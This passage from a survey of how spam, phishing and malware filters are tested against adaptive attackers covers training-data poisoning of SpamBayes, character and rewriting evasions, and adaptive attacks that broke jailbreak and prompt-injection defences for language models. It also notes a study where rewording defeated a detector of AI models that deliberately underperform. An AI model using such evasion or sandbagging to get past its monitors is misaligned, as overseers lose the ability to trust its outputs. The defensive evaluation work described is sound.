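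Afane and colleagues also used language models as filters, asking five of them to classify 400 fraud messages, mostly promises of large sums of money, and 400 legitimate ones. The table compares the models' results on the versions rewritten with examples to Gmail's and Proofpoint's results on the same collection, again with the two labels exchanged.

| Filter | Legitimate mail flagged | Original fraud caught | Rewritten fraud caught |
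|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0% | 99.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5% | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.5% | 97.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.3% | 96.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 96.5% | 77.8% |
| Gmail | 3.3% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Proofpoint | 8.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% |

Proofpoint caught the most rewritten fraud but also flagged the most legitimate mail, so the table doesn't show that it was the hardest to evade. Llama 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet did better than Gmail on both kinds of mail, while Gemini 1.5 did worse on both. All five models are well behind current ones, so the results are more useful as evidence that such filters vary than as a guide to how a new one would perform.

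A paper may also report a detection rate under attack without the rate before the attack, which is needed to calculate the attack success rate. *AURA* reports that CatBERT, a compact language model trained to detect fraudulent email, kept an 87% detection rate when attackers substituted keywords. The attack success rate would be about 3% if CatBERT had caught 90% of the same messages before the attack, but about 12% if it had caught 99%.

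*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten phishing detectors, several of which use language models, by their Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). An MCC of 1 means the verdicts were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than guessing. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. But the two sets of messages came from different collections, so Chen and colleagues caution that the drop may not be due to whether a person or a machine wrote them.

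In their more controlled experiment, they rewrote each of 1,600 phishing messages in several ways. One method mostly swapped words for synonyms, while another used a language model to rewrite the text fairly freely. Here are the MCC scores of four of the detectors.

| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
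| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

ScamLLM was almost useless against freely rewritten messages, but SpamAssassin did better on them than on messages altered with synonyms. Both sets were made from the same source messages, so the differences come from how the messages were rewritten. ScamLLM would rank well above SpamAssassin in a test that used only synonyms, and far below it in one that used only free rewriting.

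In another experiment, several language models wrote phishing from the same prompts. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the messages written by DeepSeek's model, while XGBoost, a detector based on decision trees, caught 87.8%, but both had an MCC of about 0.20 on that mail. If half of the test messages were legitimate, these scores imply that SecureNet flagged almost none of the legitimate mail and XGBoost flagged about 72% of it. Neither would be usable as a mail filter, and the catch rates alone don't show how much legitimate mail XGBoost flagged.

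Chen and colleagues also compared the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed with the ones they caught. The missed messages were about 15 percentage points less likely to contain explicit urgency, and more than 30 points less likely to mention a login or ask for information. The researchers consider the purpose of the phishing unchanged, but a message that asks less directly for a password may also obtain fewer passwords. Afane and colleagues argue instead that a calmer, more professional message is more likely to fool people, but they tested only detectors. A company could test this by sending both versions to its own staff in a phishing exercise and comparing how many people respond.

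## How retraining changes a filter's vulnerability

The attack tests described so far used fixed filters. Operators retrain deployed filters, and spammers whose mail stops getting through then look for whatever the new version misses. Retraining also lets attackers influence what the filter learns, since they wrote some of the mail it is trained on.

### One move and one countermove

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the cycle of attack and retraining as a game between an operator and a spammer. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message delivered and loses some of it for every change made to the message. The spammer's best plan is therefore the set of changes that gets the message through with the smallest loss, provided that loss is less than the gain from delivery. The operator gains from correct verdicts and loses from errors, with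 a much larger loss for hiding a legitimate message than for delivering spam. The operator starts with an ordinary Naive Bayes filter, the spammer makes the best plan against it, and the operator then adjusts the filter on the assumption that the spammer has done so.

Suppose a filter stops a message when its wording is more common in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter estimates that one wording appears in 200 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, so it stops them all. The spammer finds that adding three words typical of legitimate mail gets the message delivered, because the filter estimates that the new wording appears in only 10 spam messages and 11 legitimate ones. If each added word reduces the spammer's payoff by 1 unit and delivery increases it by 20, the spammer gains 17 units by making the change.

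| Version of the message | Legitimate copies | Spam copies expected before the spammer's move | Spam copies expected after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| With the three added words | 11 | 10 | 210 |

The operator can work out the same plan and move the 200 spam messages to the second row. The altered version is now almost certainly spam, so the filter stops it. The original wording is now safe to deliver, because no sensible spammer would still send it. (A full calculation also moves spam that already contained one or two of the words.)

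Dalvi and colleagues tested this on the Ling-Spam collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms. In these results, a hidden legitimate message counts ten times as much as a delivered spam message.

| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Legitimate messages hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
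| Ordinary filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Recalculated filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Recalculated filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The filter had caught 387 messages, and adding words to them got all of them past it. The recalculated filter then did slightly better against this attack than the original had done with no attack. It recovered less from the synonym attack, still missing 70 more messages than the original had missed with no attack.

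The recovery depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's weights, which Dalvi and colleagues accept is unlikely in practice. Barreno and colleagues also point out that if the spammer changes nothing, the recalculated filter misses some spam that the ordinary one would have caught. In the example, all 200 messages with the original wording would reach the inbox.

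Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game between spammer and filter over repeated rounds, with the spammer free to add words in each one. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once the spammer had used a set of innocent words heavily, the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer switched to others. The first set then disappeared from spam, became a sign of legitimate mail again, and could be reused. Real spammers are unlikely to follow such a regular cycle, but a tester who measured only one round could easily have seen the filter only at its best or only at its worst.

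### Poisoning the training mail

The game assumes that spammers leave the original training mail alone. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested what happens when they don't. Their target was SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. It gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

- word score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

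SpamBayes adjusts this score slightly for rare words, then combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the message. By default, it classifies a message as legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Some mail programs deliver unsure messages to the inbox, while others put them in a separate folder.

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. When the operator trains the filter on them as spam, the words' spam scores rise. The attacker needs no false labels, because even a careful person would correctly label the messages as spam.

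Suppose the training mail consists of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 1% of the legitimate mail and 0.1% of the spam. Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. After 101 attack messages containing the word, about 1% of the total, are added to the training spam, the word appears in 2.1% of the spam and its score is 0.68. A more common word, found in 40% of legitimate mail and 10% of spam, would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of less common words, such as names and technical terms, which often identify a message as legitimate.

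When an attacker controlled 1% of its 10,000 training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet discussions. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm because it lacked the slang and misspellings people use in email.

The attack messages are so long that 1% of the messages accounts for a much larger share of the text. When attack messages made up 2% of the training mail, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together. An operator could look for unusually long messages, but Nelson and colleagues expect that attackers could adjust to such checks.

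### A better catch rate and less of the mail people want

Barreno and colleagues later published fuller results, using smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker again controlled 1% of the training mail. The last attack in the table is idealised and includes every possible word.

| Training mail | Legitimate mail called legitimate | Legitimate mail called unsure | Legitimate mail called spam | Spam called spam |
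|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet attack would raise the false-positive rate from about zero to 24%, or to 53% if the mail program also files unsure messages away from the inbox. On the example day, with 400,000 legitimate messages, that would hide 96,000 or 212,000 of them. An operator who watched only the catch rate would see a big improvement, because that rate would rise from 80% to 99%.

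Honeypots would not reveal the problem. The share of mail flagged would rise from 48% to 69% on the example day, but an operator could mistake that for a surge of spam. Mail from trusted senders would give a much clearer warning.

Spammers could gain from these errors even though the filter catches more of their mail, because users who give up and switch the filter off see all the spam.

### Hiding one particular message

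In a focused attack, the attacker tries to hide a message they know is coming. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing rival bids. The contractor sends the customer spam that names competing companies, their products and their staff. If the filter trains on this spam, it may send the rival bids to the junk folder.

The attacker doesn't need to know the target message's exact text. In tests on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of each target's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets by adding 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. (The paper gives the attacker's share as 16%, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

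Such an attack would be almost impossible to detect from overall error rates. If it hid three bids on the example day, the number of hidden legitimate messages would rise from 400 to 403. To detect it, an operator would have to count false positives separately for important kinds of mail, or hear about the missing bids from the people who sent them.

### What the two defences recovered

Nelson and colleagues' first defence tests each new message before the filter trains on it. The operator trains two small filters, one with the message and one without, and compares how they classify mail with known labels. If the message causes many more errors, the operator leaves it out of the training mail. In the first trial, this defence rejected every dictionary-attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

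In the later tests by Barreno and colleagues, the defence again rejected every dictionary-attack message, along with 2.8% of the harmless legitimate messages and 3.1% of the ordinary spam. The filter trained on the remaining mail correctly classified 95% of legitimate mail, compared with 97% before any attack or defence. It caught 87% of spam, up from the original 80%, perhaps because some ordinary spam had also made the filter less accurate.

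The defence was much weaker against focused attacks. Barreno and colleagues tested it on 35 target messages, with the attacker again controlling 1% of the training mail.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets called legitimate, no defence | Targets called legitimate, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

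Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, the defence rejected only 25% of the attack messages. The defence's test set contains mail that has already arrived, but a focused attack targets a message that hasn't. Adding especially important mail, such as earlier bids, to the test set might help if the next bid resembles them, but neither paper tried it.

Testing every message this way made training about a hundred times slower. The defence may also exclude from training a new type of spam that resembles legitimate mail, because learning from it causes errors at first. An operator who retrains to keep up with new spam could then lose some of the most useful examples.

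The second defence leaves the attack messages in the training mail and moves the thresholds. The operator trains a filter on half of the mail and uses its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds for "legitimate" and "spam". This could work if the attack raised all scores but still left spam scoring higher than legitimate mail. In the test, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, and labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail. A mail program that delivers unsure messages would deliver nearly all the spam.

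### False "not spam" reports

Both papers assume that the filter learns from attack messages labeled as spam. If attackers could also get messages labeled as legitimate into the training mail, they could teach the filter to deliver spam, and Nelson and colleagues expect that this would allow more powerful attacks. Attackers could try to get those labels by opening many accounts, sending spam to them and clicking "not spam". Neither paper tested such an attack, so their results don't show how often it would succeed against a live service.

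SpamBayes's formula suggests that new spam campaigns would benefit most from false reports, unless the operator limits how much a few accounts can influence training. Suppose a new product name has appeared in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and in no legitimate mail. Fifty false reports would cut its score from about 1 to 0.09. The same 50 reports would cut the score of an established spam word, found in 10% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, only from 0.99 to 0.90.

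This attack raises the false-negative rate, but the operator may not see the increase. If the operator uses the same user reports to train and evaluate the filter, false reports will lead the operator to count delivered spam as legitimate mail. Measuring the error rate accurately requires labels that attackers can't supply, such as those from honeypots or paid graders. The operator can also train one version of the filter with user reports and another without them, then ask graders to judge the messages on which the two disagree.

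### Following attack success from one version to the next

Because each retraining produces a different filter, an attack success rate describes only the version that the tester attacked. To follow the rate over time, the tester can repeat the same steps every month:

1. Run that month's new spam through the filter version then in service, and keep the messages it catches.
2. Alter those messages under the same threat model as in earlier months.
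3. Run the altered messages through the same version and count how many it delivers.

With *D* for the number of messages caught before alteration in a month, and *E* for the number of those delivered after alteration, the rates are:

- monthly attack success rate = *E* / *D*
- pooled attack success rate = sum of *E* over all months / sum of *D* over all months

The ordinary catch rate still belongs beside these figures. The pooled rate can differ a lot from a plain average of the monthly rates.

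| Month | Caught before alteration | Delivered after alteration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 980 | 98 | 10% |
| February | 950 | 285 | 30% |
| March | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Pooled | 2,030 | 463 | 23% |

The average of the three monthly rates is 40%. It gives the March version as much weight as the others, even though that version's rate is based on only 100 messages. Pooling gives a month with little data less influence, but here it also hides how badly the March version did. A plot of the monthly rates would show the rise, and testing about the same number of caught messages each month would bring the pooled rate and the average close together.

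*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) used the pooled rate for some of its tests on malware detectors because a few detectors caught only a handful of malicious programs in some months. With so few, one or two successes can move a monthly rate from 0% to 100%.

### Two malware studies

The most detailed recent evidence on retraining and evasion comes from detectors of malicious Android apps, not from spam filters. Two 2026 studies used the same collection of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Both studies simulated attackers who added pieces of code from harmless apps to malicious ones, much as a spammer adds innocent words to an advertisement.

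McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, built an attack program that learns by trial and error which pieces to add to malware. They also used it for adversarial training, in which the defender generates altered malware, labels it as malware and trains the detector on it. They compared five ways of maintaining seven detectors. For ordinary monthly retraining, they labelled the 400 new apps each month whose classification was least certain. The table gives averages over time, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

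| How the detectors were maintained | F1 on unaltered apps | Success of attacker who knows the detector | Success of attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start only | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
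| Monthly retraining on unaltered and altered apps | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary retraining nearly doubled F1 but hardly slowed the attackers. Adversarial training stopped almost all the attacks but did little about drift, so McFadden and colleagues call drift and attacks "largely orthogonal" problems. The two still interact somewhat, because ordinary retraining undid part of the protection from adversarial training. Adding newly altered malware to each monthly update avoided most of that loss.

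The 0.6% figure probably understates the risk from an attacker who also keeps learning. The attack programs in this comparison learned their methods during the detectors' original training period and never updated them. In a separate test, an attacker with full access to the adversarially trained detectors evaded them 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker in the table, although the test periods also differed.

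Attacks succeeded far more often when they used new kinds of alteration. When McFadden and colleagues used only half of the available code pieces in adversarial training, an attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an attacker who could use the full set.

Herzog and colleagues followed a larger group of detectors from July 2022 to December 2024, again retraining them every month. In one test, they attacked each month's deployed version but kept the altered apps out of the training data. In another, they altered every malicious app and replaced the originals with the altered versions among the apps available for labelling. The attacker knew the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code. Here are the results for six of the detectors.

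| Detector | Attack success, altered apps kept out of training | Attack success, altered apps allowed in | F1 with no attack | F1 under attack, altered apps allowed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| RAMDA | 64.4% | 36.2% | 36.3 | 25.2 |
| DRMD | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

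The first column of attack rates averages the monthly rates, while the second pools the data from all months. This difference can't explain the large falls for DeepDrebin and DRMD, because a detector that attackers always evade has a rate of 100% by either method.

Thirty months of ordinary retraining gave most of these detectors no protection against this attacker. Training on altered apps helped some of them greatly, but it didn't help DREBIN, a simple detector that adds up feature weights, as many early spam filters did. Whether retraining makes a filter harder to evade may therefore depend on its learning method as well as its training data.

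In a variant of the second test, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector was so confident the app was harmless that nobody would select it for labelling. This made only some detectors easier to evade. DRMD's rate fell further, to 20.7%, while the rate for a detector called HCC rose from 82.9% to 90.9%.

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets so that adding something to an app can never lower its score, which is why no attack in the study succeeded against it. This restriction also lowered the detector's F1 when there was no attack, to 38.4 from 48.1 for a version without the restriction.

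### What would have to hold for spam

These results would apply to spam only if the alterations used in training resembled the ones spammers later use. The malware attackers only added code, whereas spammers can also delete words, disguise them or have a language model rewrite the whole message. A filter built like MalSets would resist added words but could still miss a message that no longer contained suspicious words. The jump from 8.7% to 91.3% in REPLICANT suggests that adversarial training may give little protection against a type of change it didn't cover.

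The operator would also need correct labels for enough altered spam. The collection averages about 4,700 apps a month, so labelling 400 covers roughly 8.5%. The same share of the example day's mail would be 85,000 messages. An operator could label far fewer and still learn a lot, since many spam messages are near-copies. But the altered messages that matter most are the ones the filter has delivered, and someone has to find those in the inbox before they can be labelled.

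Monthly updates may be too slow, because a new spam campaign can do much of its damage within minutes, before anyone has labelled a copy. Monthly adversarial training could still help if it prepared the filter for a general method, such as adding words common in legitimate email, rather than for one campaign's text.

Finally, the filter would have to keep its false-positive rate very low. F1 does not measure how many legitimate messages would be lost at a strict threshold, and even the best long-run averages in the two tables above were below 50. To learn to resist added words, a filter also has to train on spam full of the vocabulary of legitimate mail, and a dictionary attack consists of the same kind of message. An operator who generates such spam for training could therefore accidentally cause some of the same false positives as an attack. It would be sensible to test each retrained version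 on recent legitimate mail, including receipts, invoices and first messages from strangers, before putting it into service, and to compare how many messages it hides with how many the version it replaces hides.

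## Why one robustness score can mislead

Testing several kinds of attack every month produces many figures, but people who buy or manage filters often want just one. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) uses such a score to compare two detectors. The score, called the "adversarial robustness drop", is accuracy on ordinary test mail minus accuracy on altered mail. Like the attack success rate, it can make a weaker detector look better because that detector caught less to begin with.

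### Averaging over different attacks

Suppose filter A lets through 10% of the spam it would otherwise catch when spammers change characters and 60% when they rewrite the message, while filter B lets through 35% in either case. Both average 35%, but that average applies only to a spammer who uses both methods equally. A spammer who knows that rewriting works better against filter A will rewrite everything sent to it. On the example day, each filter catches 588,000 spam messages before alteration. Rewriting them all would get 352,800 past filter A and 205,800 past filter B.

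*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for text-message spam detectors. The study altered spam in nine ways and tested it on seven freely available models, among other systems. The table shows the share of altered spam that two of the models still caught. It omits one alteration, which reverses the order of characters on the screen, because the study found that it did not survive sending.

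| Alteration | maria_roberta | ngadou_bert |
|---|---|---|
| Space inserted in a word | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Letter inserted | 86.0% | 56.6% |
| Letter deleted | 94.1% | 70.9% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 77.8% | 55.9% |
| Similar character, such as 0 for o | 72.7% | 58.9% |
| Word replaced | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.6% | 90.6% |
| Identical-looking letter from another alphabet | 17.6% | 67.9% |
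| Average | 62.6% | 64.4% |

The averages are less than two points apart, but a spammer who picks the best method gets 82% of messages past the first model and 48% past the second. Including the alteration that can't be sent would widen the gap between the averages to more than five points, so the score also depends on whether the tester checked that each attack works in practice.

These figures are better for comparing alterations than for calculating attack success rates, because the starting catch rates are inconsistent. The maria_roberta filter caught 68% of the spam in the main test but 99.7% in the sample used for the attacks, which the researchers describe as a random selection from the same spam.

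An attack that fails against one detector may work well against another. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested changes to 100 phishing emails, counting only those each system had flagged before the changes. Adding one sentence about the email's purpose got none past a system called Jev, but got 62% past Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Another attack got 29% past Jev, so a tester who tried only the added sentence might have wrongly concluded that Jev was impossible to evade.

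### Averaging over a year

A filter with an attack success rate of 10% every month has the same yearly average as one with a rate of 60% in two months and zero in the other ten. Suppose spammers alter a tenth of the spam that the filter would otherwise catch, or 58,800 messages on the example day. The steady filter delivers 5,880 of these every day, in addition to the 12,000 spam messages it would deliver anyway. The other filter delivers 35,280 a day on top of the same 12,000 during its two bad months, so users get nearly four times as much spam as usual.

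Spammers can also take advantage of the bad months. If they send three times as much altered spam in those months, 22.5% of the year's altered spam reaches users of the second filter. The steady filter lets through 10% no matter when the spam is sent.

Monthly figures show which months were bad, but not how quickly the filter recovered within each month. Biggio and colleagues distinguish recovery after a change in the data from security evaluation, which tries to find the most important attacks before a filter goes into service. An operator needs to measure both, because a filter that did well in those tests will still eventually meet an attack that nobody thought to simulate.

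### One successful version, many copies

Suppose 2% of altered messages pass filter C and 1% pass filter D. If each attempt is independent, a spammer who tries 100 versions has an 87% chance of finding one that passes filter C and a 63% chance of finding one that passes filter D. Halving the success rate per attempt makes the search harder, but the spammer will probably still succeed.

Once a version of a spam message gets past a filter, the number of copies delivered depends on how fast the filter learns to recognise that version. If the spammer sends 100,000 copies an hour, filter C delivers about 17,000 if it starts catching them after ten minutes, and filter D delivers 600,000 if it takes six hours. Filter D has the better robustness score but delivers about 36 times as much spam from a successful campaign.

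A test that sends each version once can also make a system look weaker than it is. Salman and colleagues report that mobile operators have rules to detect large volumes of similar messages. A mail system with such rules might deliver the first copy of a message but block the thousandth.

### Filters that flag more of everything

In the text-message study, ngadou_bert did much better than maria_roberta when each faced the attack that worked best against it. But ngadou_bert also flagged 13.02% of legitimate messages as spam, compared with 0.30% for maria_roberta. Some of its apparent resistance may come from flagging more messages overall.

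The same problem affects the most robust combination of the seven models, which flags a message if any one of them does. It caught 83.4% of spam written with identical-looking letters from other alphabets, while a majority vote caught only 24.7%. But it also flags every legitimate message that ngadou_bert flags, so its false-positive rate is at least 13.02%. The rate is at most about 15.5%, the sum of all seven models' rates. Even at 13.02%, a mail filter would hide about 52,000 legitimate messages on the example day. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that catching more altered spam this way means more false positives, and recommend different settings for banking messages and for traffic with a lot of marketing.

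To compare filters fairly, a tester should first set the thresholds so that every filter hides the same share of recent legitimate mail, then run the attacks. At strict thresholds, this takes far more legitimate mail than the study's 5,000 messages. It may also be impossible for some commercial services, such as OOPSpam, which allows few thresholds because it returns only whole-number scores from 0 to 6. The best alternative is to publish each service's false-positive rate beside its attack results.

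### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of altered messages tests resistance to known attacks. Training on those attacks can improve the score without giving much protection against new ones, as the malware study *REPLICANT* found.

Salman and colleagues trained a text-message spam model on two alterations, inserted letters and invisible characters. On five similar alterations it had not seen, it scored at most 2.3 points below a model trained on all of them. But when spam contained letters from other alphabets, it caught only 79.7%, while the fully trained model caught 99.5%. Training still helped, since the original model caught 41.3%. A test limited to alterations like those used in training would have missed the remaining weakness.

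The strongest recent evidence on adaptation comes from defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 of them. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model, and others to stop instructions hidden in a document or web page from taking control of it. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence and refined them based on the results, which raised the success rate above 90% for most of the 12. Two of the defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

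Four of the defences were separate detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe, as a content filter does with mail. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so the detectors could not have flagged them without also flagging much more legitimate text. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), which covers the detection of AI models that deliberately underperform, reports that a text check's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.978 to 0.560, close to chance, after researchers reworded the phrases it relied on.

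These results don't give an attack success rate for spam filters. The automated attacks on the four detectors used each detector's confidence score, which a spammer rarely sees. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, and they did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A spammer has to keep costs low, avoid losing the accounts used for testing, and produce a message that still persuades people.

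The need for detailed feedback may be less of an obstacle than it seems, though. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence they were given, even with limited information. On a selection of the same tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A spam filter that has faced only fixed attacks should therefore not be called secure, even if it stops all of them. Nasr and colleagues argue more generally that an experiment can show that a defence is broken, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is secure.

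Some papers state these limits clearly. *PhishSigma++* (2026) presents a detector whose catch rate on phishing fell by less than one percentage point when harmless text made up to 80% of the message. It says that the result applies only to padding that isn't adapted to the detector, and does not cover forged headers or disguised links. Quoting the small drop without those conditions makes the detector seem robust to attacks that the result doesn't cover.

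### One layer of a mail system

A content filter's score may overstate how easily spam reaches users. Suppose 60% of rewritten spam gets past the content filter, but 10% gets past the checks on the sender's reputation and authentication. If the content filter and the sender checks fail independently, 6% reaches the inbox. But spam sent from a hijacked account may pass both sender checks, and then close to 60% of it reaches the inbox.

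A content filter's robustness score can also make the whole system look safer than it is. If 5% of altered spam comes from accounts whose mail skips the filter, at least that 5% gets past it, even if no attack can fool the filter.

Gmail's scanning of attachments shows how testing one component can miss or overstate a weakness in the whole system, though the threat there was malware rather than spam. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that identifies each file's type and sends it to a suitable scanner. Changing 13 bytes could make the model misidentify a file 90% of the time. A malicious PDF could then go to the wrong scanner, a weakness that testing the PDF scanner alone would have missed. But misleading the model was not enough to get a malicious file through Gmail, because other checks also examined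 the file and its name, so the 90% figure overstates the weakness of the whole system.

Google has since deployed a defence that held a well-resourced attacker to a 20% success rate against the model, even when the attacker changed 50 bytes. The researchers had also tried training the model on altered files. That made small changes less effective, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary files, which a robustness score alone would not have shown. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97%, and to below 90% when the training covered larger changes.

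According to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), Facebook's spam detection looks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally examines the content. A spammer has to pass all four stages and usually can't tell which one blocked an attempt. The first stage also makes it difficult to send the thousands of test messages that many published attacks need. Experiments that let an attacker query a content model freely leave out the other three stages and the obstacles they create.

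### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether criminals use the mathematical attacks common in research, in which the attacker calculates how each small change will affect a model's score. They examined a security company's detector of phishing websites, which had given uncertain results for 9,174 pages in July 2022. They looked through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector.

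The tricks were simple. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped images, and 16 left the name out. Some pages combined several tricks. The researchers saw no clear sign of the mathematical methods but accept that they can't rule them out from the finished pages. The sample also excludes any pages that the detector confidently judged harmless, which are the ones that evaded it most successfully.

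Simple attacks are attractive because they take little effort, but researchers often measure effort poorly. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but took 42 days. One person finished in 12 days with 608 queries, and another team used 9,982, apparently by automating most of the attack. The winners' attack looks easiest if effort is measured in queries, but a criminal might well prefer either of the others. The number of days is also only a rough measure, because the winners spent part of the time waiting to see what their rivals did. Apruzzese and colleagues reported in their 2023 slides that only 3 of the 88 research papers they reviewed gave any cost in money.

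Researchers disagree about which attacks to test. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumes a powerful attacker because a defence that works only against weak ones may fail without warning. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that companies should prioritise likely attacks, and that a defence can be worthwhile if it makes attacks too expensive. For spam, the cost argument seems stronger in the short run, because most spammers need a cheap method that works at scale. But Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence dates from 2021 and 2022, before language models made it easy to rewrite a message many times. Adaptive attacks are probably much cheaper now, so it makes sense to test filters against both kinds of attacker and publish the results separately.

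### What a single score is good for

A single score is still useful for comparing how well two learning methods resist a particular attack, provided both are tested on the same messages. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* makes this kind of comparison for an attacker who can change an email's wording but can't see the model's weights, training data or confidence scores. The comparison is informative for that kind of attacker, but may not hold for others.

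Developers also need a quick check that an update hasn't broken anything. If the same 1,000 altered messages succeed 12% of the time against the old version and 25% against the new one, the update has probably done some harm. The messages should stay the same for this check, because otherwise developers can't tell whether the filter or the test caused the change in the rate. A good result shows only that the update didn't bring back a known weakness.

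A long list of figures doesn't settle whether to release a new version of a filter. It also gives a vendor more opportunities to advertise the best result and leave out the rest, which choosing a single score before the test prevents.

A filter's worst result across attacks is a better single score than its average, since attackers can choose their method. But the worst result depends on how hard the tester tried. Adding another attack can never improve it, so a filter tested against three attacks may look better than an equally good one tested against thirty.

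### A short test report

A tester can keep these uses by publishing a few figures in a fixed format. The results below are for an invented filter. Its threshold is set each month to hide 0.1% of legitimate mail, and the tester attacks 1,000 messages that the filter caught. The first table gives the attack success rates.

| Invented filter, attack success rate | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
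|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes, no feedback | 9% | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rewriting, no feedback | 18% | 19% | 20% | 47% | 24% | 22% |
| Rewriting, up to 20 test messages | 52% | 55% | 54% | 83% | 63% | 61% |

With 1,000 messages in each test, the margin of error is at most about three percentage points. The rest of the report fits in a second table.

| Invented filter, other results | Result |
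|---|---|
| False-positive rate in June (95% interval) | 0.10% (0.08–0.12%), from 100,000 legitimate messages |
| False-negative rate in June (95% interval) | 2.0% (1.8–2.2%), from 20,000 spam messages |
| Worst case | 83%, for rewriting with test messages in April |
| Attacker cost for each version that passes | $2 and 20 minutes of work |
| Time to recovery | 25 minutes for a typical campaign, 4 hours for a slow one |

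The 18 attack success rates average 32%, which would hide what happened in April. If the filter normally catches 98% of spam, the worst attack that month would have cut its catch rate to about 17%. Character changes worked no better than usual, so the developers should look for something that affected only rewritten messages, such as an update to the part of the filter that scores wording.

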